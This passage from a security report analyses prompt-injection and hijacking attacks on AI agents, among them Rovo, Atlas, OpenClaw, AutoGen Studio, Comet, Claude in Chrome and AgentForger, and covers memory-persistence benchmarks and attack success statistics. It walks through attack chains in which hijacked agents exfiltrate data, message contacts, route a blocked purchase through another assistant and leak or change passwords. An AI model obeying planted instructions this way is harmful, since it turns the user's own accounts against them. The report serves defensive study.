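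Atlassian accepted the problem but took much longer to fix it. The Rovo report was submitted on 4 November 2025. Atlassian assessed it in January, paid $6,000, and deployed a fix on 8 July 2026. Varonis' account of Reprompt was public for most of that time, so anyone who read it could have tried the same idea on Rovo. Atlassian made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. loacker confirmed that the links no longer insert and run an attacker's instructions.

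### Links that lead to an instruction

An agent can also pick up an attacker's instruction from the page a link leads to, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Inspecting the address doesn't reveal the attack, because the address itself is harmless.

Zenity presented tests of this kind at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, using Atlas, an OpenAI browser with an agent that could use websites on its owner's behalf. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the first test began with a user asking Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment planted under the post led the agent to a page with the attacker's instructions. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was signed in, read the contact list and sent a message to every contact.

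According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the message invited each contact to sign up for the newsletter too. A contact who asked a similar agent to sign up might have triggered the same attack, and it could have spread this way. WhatsApp was delivering messages from a signed-in user's browser, so the attack did not involve a flaw in the app or its encryption.

In the other test, Atlas put a tablet in the basket of a signed-in Amazon account and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. Atlas then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant on the same page, to place the order, and Rufus did. Gulf News reports that this needed no manipulation of Rufus. Rufus was another confused deputy, because it could not tell that the request served someone other than the account holder.

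SecurityWeek compares the effect to a return of cross-site request forgery (CSRF). Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading or interfering with another, so a malicious script on a page could not have opened the user's WhatsApp contacts. Atlas could open them because it worked across all the sites where its user was signed in and carried an instruction from one to another. CSRF tokens and cookie settings don't help either, since the agent opens the real site and uses its buttons much as a person would.

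An instruction on a web page faces more obstacles than one in a link's address. The user must first give the agent a suitable task, and the model must then follow text it reads as web content. Defences that train a model to distrust such text therefore have a chance of working. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) reports that Zenity had to get past several of OpenAI's security measures. Zenity examined browser tools from five companies, reported more than 20 flaws among them, and found Atlas the best protected. With parameter-to-prompt injection, the attacker only needs the user to click a link, and the instruction reaches the model looking like the user's own.

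A vendor can repair a page that submits text from its web address, as Atlassian did, but there is no equivalent repair for an agent whose purpose is to read web pages and act on what it finds. According to SecurityWeek, this is why there was no easy patch for Atlas.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI fixed these attacks. Zenity reported them in January 2026, and in August SecurityWeek described them as unpatched. The Indian Express quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue. Both accounts could be partly right, because an update can make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. Neither outlet reports that anyone retested the attacks after the update.

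OpenAI had planned to discontinue Atlas on 9 August, a few days after the presentation. That alone doesn't resolve the problem, because the company was moving browsing into its ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI says the strengthened protections also cover the app's browsing features.

### The document route into Rovo

Fixing a link flaw can leave other ways to steal data through an assistant. While Atlassian was still working on the link flaw in Rovo, another firm, PromptArmor, reported an attack that didn't need it. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who finds a document online, uploads it to Rovo and asks for help organising Jira tickets. The document contains a hidden instruction, so when Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as the user asked, it also adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's site and opens that address. If the user returns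 to the chat later, the chat shows suggested changes to the tickets and no sign of the theft.

PromptArmor calls this a "zero-click" attack. The Hacker News (2026) objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the document and ask it to do something. The objection is fair, but both actions are normal uses of the product, and an employee who never clicks suspicious links might do them every week. PromptArmor adds that the instruction could come from other material Rovo reads, such as a support ticket, in which case the user wouldn't need to upload anything.

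In PromptArmor's test, the attack worked even with Rovo's web search turned off, using a setting that Atlassian provides to administrators. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but still let it open web addresses, including ones it had just built from the company's own data. No other group appears to have reproduced this result, but the explanation is specific enough for Atlassian or a customer to check.

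Both the hidden document and the tampered link leaked private data by having Rovo build it into a web request. Atlassian's July fix stopped links from starting this process. According to PromptArmor, the document attack still worked when the firm published on 5 August, four weeks after the fix, though it is unclear whether the fix was meant to cover documents. PromptArmor had reported the document attack on 23 May and received a case number two days later, but got no further reply to its follow-ups in June and July.

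The Hacker News looked for an update on 8 August and found none. It is unknown whether Atlassian has closed the document route since then, so a company that uses Rovo should assume it is open until Atlassian confirms otherwise. Varonis warns that customers can't uninstall Rovo completely. According to The Hacker News, though, administrators can block it for particular apps, and those on the Enterprise plan can also limit it to particular groups of users. On a site with several Jira products, Rovo's chat and search remain available as long as any of those products has Rovo switched on.

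## When does control of an agent become control of the account?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker depended on an agent to carry out orders. Agent hijacking becomes account takeover when the attacker also obtains a way into the account that doesn't require the agent, such as a password or a session.

### A link that gave away OpenClaw's token

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source personal assistant that people usually run on their own computers. Its users connect it to services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and many let it run commands on the computer. A program called the gateway controls the agent, and the user manages the gateway through a web page. The page stores the gateway's access token in the browser and sends the token when it connects to the gateway.

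CVE-2026-25253 is the catalogue number of a flaw in that page. OpenClaw's official advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026) reproduces in a public database, describes how a link could expose the token:

1. The victim clicks a link that opens their own control page but gives the attacker's server as the gateway's address.
2. The page accepts the address without checking it and connects as soon as it loads.
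3. The page sends the stored token to the attacker's server as part of the connection.

According to the advisory, the token gave the attacker operator access to the gateway. The attacker could change the agent's settings and run code on the computer that hosted it. The gateway accepted commands from anyone who presented a valid bearer token. The attack did not involve prompt injection, so a model that resisted every malicious instruction would not have prevented it.

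OpenClaw had safeguards against dangerous commands, but an attacker with the token could turn them off. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), an account by the security firm that reported the flaw, explains that OpenClaw asks the user before running such commands by default. Users can also confine commands to a container, isolated from the rest of the computer. The gateway managed both safeguards, and the token carried permission to change them, so the attacker didn't need to find a flaw in either. AgentForger exploited a similar weakness by having ChatGPT's builder turn off approvals.

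Control of the gateway can also give an attacker access to the user's other accounts. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes a separate case from January 2026 in which a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet and could read credentials for connected services from OpenClaw's configuration file. Someone who copied those credentials could use them without OpenClaw, and replacing the gateway's token would not cancel them.

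The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and dates the fixed version, 2026.1.29, to 30 January 2026. The score is high because the attack is easy, needs no existing access and could expose or alter everything on the system. It would have been 9.8 if the attack had required no action from the victim. depthfirst published its account on 1 February, so users had two days to update before the method became public. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reports that on 3 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a working demonstration but no real attacks. That was too early to rule out later attacks.

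The fixed version asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. This stops the automatic leak, but the user still has to recognise a bad address. Other parts of OpenClaw had related flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes one from February that let a tool make OpenClaw connect to an address the tool supplied. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported that OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to an address supplied by the model. That flaw was narrower because the address had to be on the same computer.

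### Why a local-only agent was still exposed

Most people set up OpenClaw's gateway to accept connections only from the computer it runs on (known as listening on localhost or loopback). An attacker elsewhere can't connect to such a gateway, even with the right token. The tampered link could still steal the token, because the victim's browser made an outgoing connection to the attacker's server, but the attacker needed a way to reach the gateway before they could use it.

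depthfirst found one in the victim's browser, which runs on the same computer as the gateway. A script on the attacker's page could ask the browser to connect to the gateway, and the gateway would see a local connection. The same-origin policy limits what a page can do with other sites, but it doesn't block WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages. For these, the browser reports which site the page came from in a header called Origin, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection.

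OpenClaw's gateway didn't check that header, so the attacker's page could connect through the victim's browser, present the stolen token and send commands. According to depthfirst, the attack took milliseconds after the victim opened the page, and the victim didn't have to type or approve anything.

Fixing the link did not end this kind of attack. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* describes another attack, ClawJacked, that didn't need a stolen token. A malicious page connected to the local gateway and guessed its password. It could make hundreds of attempts per second because the gateway's rate limit exempted connections from the same computer. After finding the password, the page registered itself as a trusted device without alerting the user.

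TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* reports that OpenClaw fixed ClawJacked within 24 hours and that users should install version 2026.2.25 or later. That version number is about four weeks later than the link fix's, so websites could apparently still reach the gateway between the two fixes.

### The same trust in another framework

Microsoft (2026) found a similar mistake in AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft Research tool for building and trying out agents. In its report of 18 June, Microsoft named the attack AutoJack. The attack exploited a local service that started the programs agents use as tools. The service used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

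AutoGen Studio's login check skipped this service because its designers expected the service to do its own check. It never did, so turning on login for the rest of the application didn't protect it. The service also took the command to run from the address used to connect to it, and had no list of permitted programs. Anyone who could connect could run any command with the developer's privileges.

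To demonstrate the attack, Microsoft built an agent that summarised web pages and ran it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. The researchers gave the agent the address of a malicious page. When the agent's browser loaded the page, a script on it connected to AutoGen Studio and opened the Windows calculator, a harmless stand-in for a command an attacker might choose. The script ran without the model following any instruction on the page, so an attacker only had to get the agent to open it, for example by planting a comment on a news site.

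Unlike OpenClaw, AutoGen Studio checked the Origin header and accepted only local pages. Microsoft argues that this works for a person's browser but fails for an agent's, because anything the agent loads counts as local. That is doubtful for ordinary web pages, because a browser normally sets the Origin to the site that served the page, whether a person or an agent is using it. A page from an outside site should therefore have failed the check. Microsoft describes its demonstration as local, which may explain why the page passed. The argument is stronger for an agent that can run its own code outside a browser, because that code can set the header to any value.

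Despite this difference, both products treated a local connection as a sign that the user had made it. Microsoft's fix makes the service go through the normal login check and stops it from reading commands from the address.

Probably few people were exposed to AutoJack. Microsoft says the vulnerable service never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python software, but The Hacker News (2026) found it in two pre-release builds there, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. The ordinary installation, version 0.4.2.2, doesn't contain the service. Anyone who installed one of those pre-release builds can't rely on Microsoft's assurance.

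Finished products have the problem too. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that Perplexity's Comet browser let its agent open local services. Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge had protections against this, but Zenity bypassed both. Zenity could use developer tools on the victim's computer to run commands there through Comet and Gemini, and to corrupt a database through Edge. The overview gives no success rates, but these results make it harder to dismiss AutoJack as a fault confined to an experimental tool.

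### A calendar invitation and a password vault

An attacker who controls a browser agent can take over accounts without a control token, because the agent can use the sites where its owner is signed in. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (March 2026) reported on PleaseFix, Zenity's name for a family of attacks on browser agents. Two of these attacks, which Zenity calls PerplexedBrowser, targeted Comet. One made Comet read files on the user's computer and send them to the attacker, and the other targeted the password manager 1Password.

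1Password stores a person's logins in an encrypted vault. Signing in from a new device requires both the account password and a Secret Key, which 1Password can't recover, so a stolen password alone is not enough. But a user who has already signed in through the browser extension doesn't need to enter either. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* found that an unlocked extension signed the user in to 1Password's website automatically, and that it could stay unlocked for up to eight hours by default.

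The attack required the user to have the extension installed and unlocked in Comet, with automatic sign-in left on. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions far down in its description, where the user was unlikely to look. When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, Comet followed the attacker's instructions.

In one test, Comet opened the 1Password vault, revealed the username and password for a stored login, and sent them to the attacker. This put the account for that login at risk, even though the attacker hadn't taken over 1Password itself.

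In the other test, Comet changed the 1Password account's password to one chosen by the attacker, then copied out the email address and Secret Key. Websites often ask for the current password before allowing a change, so that someone who finds an unlocked computer can't take over the account. But the extension filled in the current password for Comet, so the check offered no protection. The attacker then had everything needed to sign in from another device.

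Zenity Labs says multi-factor authentication would have stopped the attacker from signing in with the new password. Single sign-on, where an employer manages the login, would have stopped Comet from changing the password without an administrator's approval. But neither would have stopped Comet from reading logins in the unlocked vault.

Zenity Labs reported the attacks to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, and Zenity agrees that the attack did not exploit the password manager directly. 1Password still published an advisory with new protective options on 30 January 2026. Users can turn off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. The confirmation appears in a pop-up that the browser's agent can't see, which should make it harder for a hijacked agent to approve its own request.

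On 13 February, Perplexity improved its detection of prompt injection, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and added a setting that bars the agent from chosen sites. Zenity Labs considers the last of these the strongest, because it works even when a prompt injection succeeds. But users had to list the sites themselves, and 1Password had left automatic sign-in on by default. Anyone who kept both products' default settings still depended largely on Comet detecting the attack.

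Perplexity also blocked Comet from opening local files, which addressed the other PerplexedBrowser attack. Zenity later got past that block twice and reported both methods to Perplexity.

### A mailbox that opens other accounts

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that used a mailbox to take over accounts elsewhere. Claude in Chrome is an Anthropic extension that lets the company's model, Claude, read and operate pages in a user's browser. For the attack to work, the user had to be signed in to Gmail, have an email from the attacker in the inbox, and ask Claude to summarise recent messages.

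Hidden instructions in the email led Claude to run the attacker's script on the Gmail page. The script could read the inbox because it ran in the user's session. Zenity Labs reports that this worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting, because running a script did not require approval for the site. Once the script was running, the attacker did not have to persuade Claude to take each further step.

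Access to a mailbox is often enough to get into other accounts, because many services send login codes or password-reset messages there. In the Slack test, the attacker's server entered the victim's email address on Slack's sign-in page. Slack emailed a code to the victim, and the script found it in Gmail and sent it to the attacker. The attacker used the code to sign in to Slack and no longer needed the victim's browser.

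Zenity Labs also took over an X account by resetting its password, and a Claude account by intercepting its emailed login link. The Claude account gave access to earlier chats, uploaded files and any connectors the victim had authorised. The attacker could therefore instruct an assistant with access to the victim's other services directly, without hiding the instructions in an email.

These takeovers depended on codes or links sent by email. An account that also required a code from an authenticator app would presumably have been harder to take over, since that code isn't sent by email. Zenity Labs doesn't report testing this.

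In another test, the script gave the attacker's Google account permission to edit every file in the victim's Google Drive. The victim had to approve a plan that included Drive, which could seem reasonable if Claude was already helping with email. The attacker could then open the files from their own account, and changing the victim's password or ending the victim's sessions would not remove that access.

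Zenity Labs submitted reports to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026. Anthropic closed the first as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its vulnerability programme. Zenity Labs says the risks remained when it published, and SecurityWeek also describes the findings as unpatched. Neither explains Anthropic's reasons or reports how often the attack succeeded. Users can avoid this route by not letting the extension read email, but Zenity Labs warns that the instructions could come from any other page the agent reads.

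### What the attacker holds and how to end it

The right response depends on what the attacker has obtained, and one attack can provide several kinds of access.

| What the attacker holds | Example | Does the attacker still need the agent? | What the user must do to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over one task | Comet reading a vault | Yes | Stop the task |
| The agent's control token | OpenClaw | Yes, but the model doesn't have to be fooled | Replace the token and close every open connection |
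| The ability to run commands on the computer | OpenClaw and AutoJack | No, once the attacker's own program is running | Disconnect and clean the computer, then replace credentials stored on it |
| A session at another service | Slack after the Claude in Chrome attack | No | Sign out every session at that service |
| A sharing permission | Google Drive | No | Remove the attacker from each shared file |
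| A password | A login copied from 1Password | No | Change the password and sign out every session |

Stopping the task doesn't recover anything the agent has already sent. If Comet has sent out a login, the user must also change that password. A victim whose 1Password account now has a password the attacker chose may have to recover the account before doing anything else.

The victim should cut off the attacker's access to the mailbox before securing the accounts that depend on it. If a script is still reading the victim's Gmail, signing the attacker out of Slack may achieve little, because the attacker can request another code.

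Replacing a token cuts off access only if the software stops accepting the old one and closes connections opened with it. In OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.8, replacing the gateway's shared token left existing connections open, according to GitLab's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026). GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026) describes the same problem with tokens for individual devices, which version 2026.3.31 fixed.

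GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026) adds that before version 2026.4.15, a running gateway could keep accepting an old token until someone restarted it. In February, depthfirst had advised users to replace tokens that might have leaked. Anyone who did so without restarting the gateway could have left an attacker connected.

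## What changes when the agent keeps acting after the first request?

An attacker who has hijacked an agent but not taken over the account can return only if the agent is persistent. The table compares a single injected request, such as a hidden line in a document that a user asks an assistant to summarise, with a persistent agent like the one AgentForger created.

| | Single injected request | Persistent agent taking an attacker's orders |
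|---|---|---|
| When the attacker must know what to ask for | Before planting the text | Any time, including after seeing earlier results |
| How often the attack can act | Once each time an assistant reads the text | On every run, or 288 times a day in AgentForger |
| What the victim can see | The assistant's answer, and perhaps its steps | Little during a run, but the agent and its schedule stay in the account |
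| What ends it | The end of the task or conversation | Someone removing the agent or cutting off its access |
| Whether new instructions can arrive | Usually not | Yes, with each message from the attacker |

What an attacker can steal probably depends most on when they have to choose it. Someone who hides an instruction in a document has to choose before knowing what the victim has. They can ask for anything that looks important, but they can't follow up on the answer. With a persistent agent, they can ask for a map of the company, read it and then pick a target. Zenity demonstrated about a dozen scenarios with its forged agent. Reprompt falls between these two cases because the attacker's server could send Copilot new instructions, but only until the chain of requests broke.

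A user at the screen during a single injected request may still miss it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers what appears to be the same public competition that NIST described. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it. Participants did this 8,648 times.

A persistent agent runs when nobody is watching, but a scheduled agent must be stored somewhere for the scheduler to start it, which gives investigators something to find. A single injected request may leave only a few lines in a log. Zenity, the vendor, says its own monitoring product lists a forged agent like any other, with its owner, triggers, connected apps and instructions.

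An injection normally ends with the conversation because the model no longer receives the injected text. It can end sooner because a model can read only a limited amount at once, and *Zombie Agents* (2026) explains that some agents drop the oldest material to make room for new material. But an injection can also save an instruction to memory, as in Radware's attack on ChatGPT. *MemHarmBench* (2026) notes that a saved instruction can still apply after the original text is gone, so a single injected request can create persistent control.

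### What repetition does to the odds

Repeated runs improve an attacker's odds when the agent belongs to the user and the attacker has to trick it. For example, an employee might build an agent that reads their inbox every five minutes, and an attacker might send them an email containing an injected instruction.

Suppose also that the instruction succeeds in an illustrative 2 per cent of runs, and that runs are independent. The chance that 50 runs all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one success is about 64 per cent. Those runs take just over four hours. Over a full day's 288 runs, the chance of at least one success is 99.7 per cent. In general, for a success rate *p* and *n* independent runs, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

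The illustration is within the range researchers have measured. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections found on public web pages, reports success rates from 0.6 per cent of trials for closed-source models to 4.2 per cent for small ones. If runs are independent, those rates give a 26 to 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 runs.

But real attempts are not independent, and several published tests show how much this matters. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for two Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older Claude model, and VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface without extra safeguards. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the attacker could revise the injection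 after each failure. The last column below gives the prediction from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

| Model | Source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Schneier | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
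| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 30.66% within 64 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 65.23% within 64 | 27% |

Repetition helped attackers less than it would have if each run were independent, in every case except GPT-5.5. One likely reason is that some attacks work much better than others. In an extreme case, 2 per cent of malicious emails might work every time and the rest never, for an average success rate of 2 per cent. Running the agent 50 times on one email would then still give a 2 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 64 per cent if the runs were independent.

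*BrowseSafe++* supports this explanation. Of the seven agents it tested, Sonnet 5 was the hardest to attack, with an attack success rate that corresponds to 314 of the 1,024 tasks. On 284 of those 314 tasks, attacks also succeeded against all six other agents, even though the researchers had developed the attacks on each agent separately. Some situations seem easy to exploit whichever model is running.

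The GPT-5.5 result shows the opposite effect. The original injections almost never worked, but an attacker who could learn from each failure succeeded on nearly two-thirds of the tasks. An email that sits unchanged in an inbox doesn't improve after a failure, so 64 per cent is probably too high for it, especially if the agent skips messages it has already handled. The figure could be too low for an attacker who can see the agent's replies and send improved versions.

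Repetition also gives the defender more chances to catch the attack. In the study of injections on public web pages, closed-source models detected the injection in 25.1 per cent of trials, about 40 times as often as the injection worked. If detections were independent, the chance of at least one detection in ten runs would be 94 per cent. But in an unattended run, a detection stops later attempts only if the agent blocks the sender or a warning reaches someone.

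These figures also leave out some of the harm that persistence can cause. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) points out that several widely used benchmarks count an attack only if it succeeds in the same turn in which the malicious text arrives. An instruction that the agent stores on Monday and follows on Thursday would count as a failed attack.

### When the agent works for the attacker

An attacker doesn't have to trick a forged agent on each run, because the agent's standing instructions come from the attacker. An email from the attacker therefore looks like an order from the agent's principal, the person it is supposed to act for.

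The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, shows why this is hard for a model to detect. It ranks instructions by their source: OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then those of the user. Material that a tool returns, such as an email the agent has opened, has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in it as information. This rule should protect an employee's own mail-reading agent from a stranger's email.

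But a developer or user can delegate authority to such material. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant, which should normally follow the instruction files in the project it is working on. AgentForger's standing instructions similarly gave authority to emails from one address. An agent that followed OpenAI's ranking correctly could therefore have treated those emails as orders. The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet follow it fully, so the document can't show how the test agent reached its decisions.

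A legitimate agent could have almost the same configuration. An employee might build one to carry out requests she emails from a private account while travelling, with approval requests turned off because she can't answer them. Little besides the address would distinguish her agent from the forged one, and the model can't reliably verify who owns an address.

Some good security advice fails for the same reason. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises people whose agents read an inbox to specify exactly which addresses can trigger them. The forged agent did specify an address, but the attacker had chosen it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that software check every tool call against what the signed-in user is allowed to do. The forged agent would have passed that check because the employee was allowed to read the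 mail and files it searched.

Better resistance to prompt injection doesn't solve this problem. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's model succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios. That is a large improvement for users whose own agents read untrusted pages. But such tests measure whether an outsider can divert an agent from its assigned task, and the forged agent was doing the task it was assigned.

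Whoever sends an order, a model might still refuse to do something harmful, such as sending colleagues a fake login page. But mapping the organisation and searching for important documents are normal tasks for an agent built from a "Chief of Staff" template. Refusals are also unreliable for more suspicious orders, since the test agent sent the phishing message and collected passwords.

More runs mainly let an attacker who controls a forged agent's standing instructions give it more tasks, with up to 2,016 opportunities a week at AgentForger's rate. The attacker can also reword an order that the agent refuses or misunderstands, so repetition may improve the odds that it succeeds. By contrast, an attacker trying to inject an instruction may need only one success, after which further runs add little.

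### Is this a new class of attack?

Zenity's press release presents AgentForger as evidence of "a new class of AI security risk", in which attackers create AI insiders with an employee's identity and access. The Decoder reports the claim as a new class of attack. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* also calls the flaw a form of cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a much older class. Both descriptions could be right if attackers used CSRF to create a new kind of threat.

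Several older attacks leave behind something the attacker can keep using. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves a script in a website's content, such as a comment. The script runs in the session of each person who opens the page, until the site removes it. It can also fetch new commands from the attacker's server while the page stays open.

Malicious mail-forwarding rules, which copy a victim's incoming messages to an outside address, are closer to AgentForger. The mail provider runs these rules on its servers, so there is no malicious program on the victim's computer, and changing the password may not remove the rule. In 2007, the security researcher Petko Petkov showed that a malicious web page could use CSRF to add such a rule to a signed-in Gmail user's account. He warned that existing rules would keep working after Google fixed the flaw. AgentForger also turned one forged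 action into lasting access that fixing the page would not remove.

Consent phishing is the strongest precedent. The attacker creates an app and tricks a user into authorising it, often by making it look like a familiar product. The app receives an access token and can usually renew it, so it keeps working while the user is away. One approval can cover mail, files, calendars and chat. The attacker can change what the app does at any time. They could also connect it to a language model, which would give it much the same abilities as Zenity's agent.

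Security researchers had also described parts of the attack for AI systems before Zenity published. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (January 2026) lists persistence and command and control among seven stages of attacks that begin with a prompt. *Deploy AI Agent*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes attackers who launch an agent in a victim's environment, write its instructions, give it excessive permissions and disable user interactions. The entry appears to predate AgentForger but closely matches it. Zenity had also contributed to the catalogue a case in which attackers used an OpenAI service as a hidden control channel.

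AgentForger is arguably new because it gives the attacker so much for so little work. A forwarding rule can copy thousands of emails but can't pick out the important ones. A stored script normally works on only one site, and the attacker has to write code for that site. A consent-phishing app can reach several services, but someone has to build and host it, and the victim sees a consent screen for an unfamiliar app. With AgentForger, the attacker wrote short instructions in ordinary English. OpenAI's product supplied the model, hosting, scheduler and connections, and the requests came from an app that the victim's company already allowed.

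MITRE notes that attackers lose some control over an agent when they let it decide how to reach a goal. A forwarding rule does the same thing every time, whereas an agent with vague instructions might email the wrong person or do something conspicuous.

On balance, calling this a "new class of attack" overstates its novelty. Attackers had used forged requests to gain lasting access long before AI agents existed, and consent phishing already gave them continuing access across services. AgentForger added a general-purpose agent that an attacker could create without writing software or asking for new consent. This makes an old kind of attack available to less skilled people and lets them use it for a wider range of tasks.

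Because of these similarities, defenders can reuse some existing controls. Many organisations already block automatic forwarding to outside addresses and restrict which apps employees can authorise. They can treat a new scheduled agent the same way, as a grant of lasting access that someone should confirm and administrators should be able to see.

A reviewer can tell everything a forwarding rule will do by reading it, but the forged agent's instructions were only to carry out whatever a certain sender asked. A reviewer could have seen who gave the orders and which apps the agent could use, but not what it would do next. Limiting what an agent can reach is therefore more dependable than judging whether its instructions look harmless. For example, a ban on outside email applies to every order, including those the attacker hasn't written yet.

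## Where do planted instructions survive, and how often do they work later?

An instruction can outlast the conversation that delivered it only if something stores it and a later run reads it. A persistence channel is any place where an attacker's instruction or authority survives this way. AgentForger used a schedule, which an employee could find by looking through the agents in their account. Other channels are harder to check because they hold things the agent is supposed to remember.

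### Four persistence channels

| Channel | What it holds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A standing task and the times to run it | At each scheduled time, with or without the user |
| Long-term memory | Facts and preferences saved from earlier conversations | In every conversation, or when a search of the memory finds a match |
| Instruction and settings files | Rules for a project, or commands that run automatically | Usually in every session, though the agent reads some files only when it needs them |
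| Installed tools | Descriptions, instructions and data that come with the tool | When the agent loads or uses the tool |

A schedule starts the agent, but a planted memory has no effect until the user opens a conversation, and it may have none even then if the conversation is about something else. The attacker can't predict the timing as well, but the instruction can stay in memory until the user reveals something valuable.

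Instruction files are common in coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md. Users write these files to explain how a project works, and the agent can update them. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bad Memory* that people also copy such files from public collections. Anyone who copies a file adopts every rule in it, including any that an attacker added.

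Settings files can hold commands as well as text. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory file and a setting that takes effect whenever the user submits a prompt. The changes applied to every project and survived restarts. Anthropic has since fixed this vulnerability.

An installed tool can deliver instructions through its description, which the model reads to learn how to use it, or through the data it returns. Cleaning the agent's memory may not be enough if the tool that altered it is still installed. The agent can also keep relying on an approval after the situation has changed.

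In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an early attack on memory, which he called SpAIware. He planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the chatbot keep sending data out in later conversations. In 2025 he showed that an attacker could plant memories in Google's Gemini as well. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that vendors soon patched most of the flaws shown in such demonstrations. The patches protected users from those particular attacks, but nobody had measured how often such attacks worked or which kinds of memory were most exposed.

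### From a note to the wrong payee

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack cross-session stored prompt injection and divide it into four stages. An example from *MemHarmBench* shows how the stages connect. A company's records list Northstar Travel as the payee for an expense report.

1. **Entry.** An assistant imports a note that tells it to name a different company, Harbor Clearing, in future expense summaries.
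2. **Storage.** The assistant saves this as a standing rule. The session ends, and someone deletes the note.
3. **Retrieval.** In a new session, the user asks for a summary of the expense report, and the saved rule becomes part of the model's input.
4. **Action.** The assistant writes the summary and names Harbor Clearing as the payee.

The attacker doesn't have to be present for the last two stages or know what the user will ask. Many memory systems summarise or rephrase what they save, so the stored text may differ from the original. An investigator who searches the memory for the note's wording could miss the rule.

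Xie and colleagues also classify these attacks by where the text came from, which channel stored it, how it gets back to the model, and what the attacker wants to change. They group the channels into the agent's memory, its files, and data kept by connected tools and applications. They don't mention schedules, which would probably belong in the third group. The text can get back to the model when the system always loads it, a search finds it, or the agent opens a file or uses a tool. The attacker may want to change the agent's preferences, its actions, or the facts it relies on.

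The Harbor Clearing rule entered the agent's memory from an outside document. It changed a fact in the summary, which might lead the user to pay the wrong company.

### Five experiments with different starting points

*Zombie Agents* started with the malicious text on a web page, outside the agents' memory. It gave agents tasks that led them to the page, then 20 unrelated tasks, and counted how often they carried out the attacker's command during the unrelated tasks.

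Das and colleagues also started their attack outside the memory, with one email to a simulated mail assistant. After reading it, the assistant went through up to 100 ordinary sessions before the user mentioned something sensitive, such as their income or a medical condition. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed the attacker all the personal details in the user's message.

*MemHarmBench* also started with text outside the agent's memory, but its task made the agent more likely to save it. The task was to adopt a working convention, and the experiment allowed one follow-up request if the agent had not saved it. The agent then got a normal task in a new session, with the original text removed. The main test ran 288 cases three times on each of four combinations of agent and model. The convention came from outside content, such as an imported document, in two-thirds of the cases, and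 from an instruction by a collaborator with few privileges in the rest.

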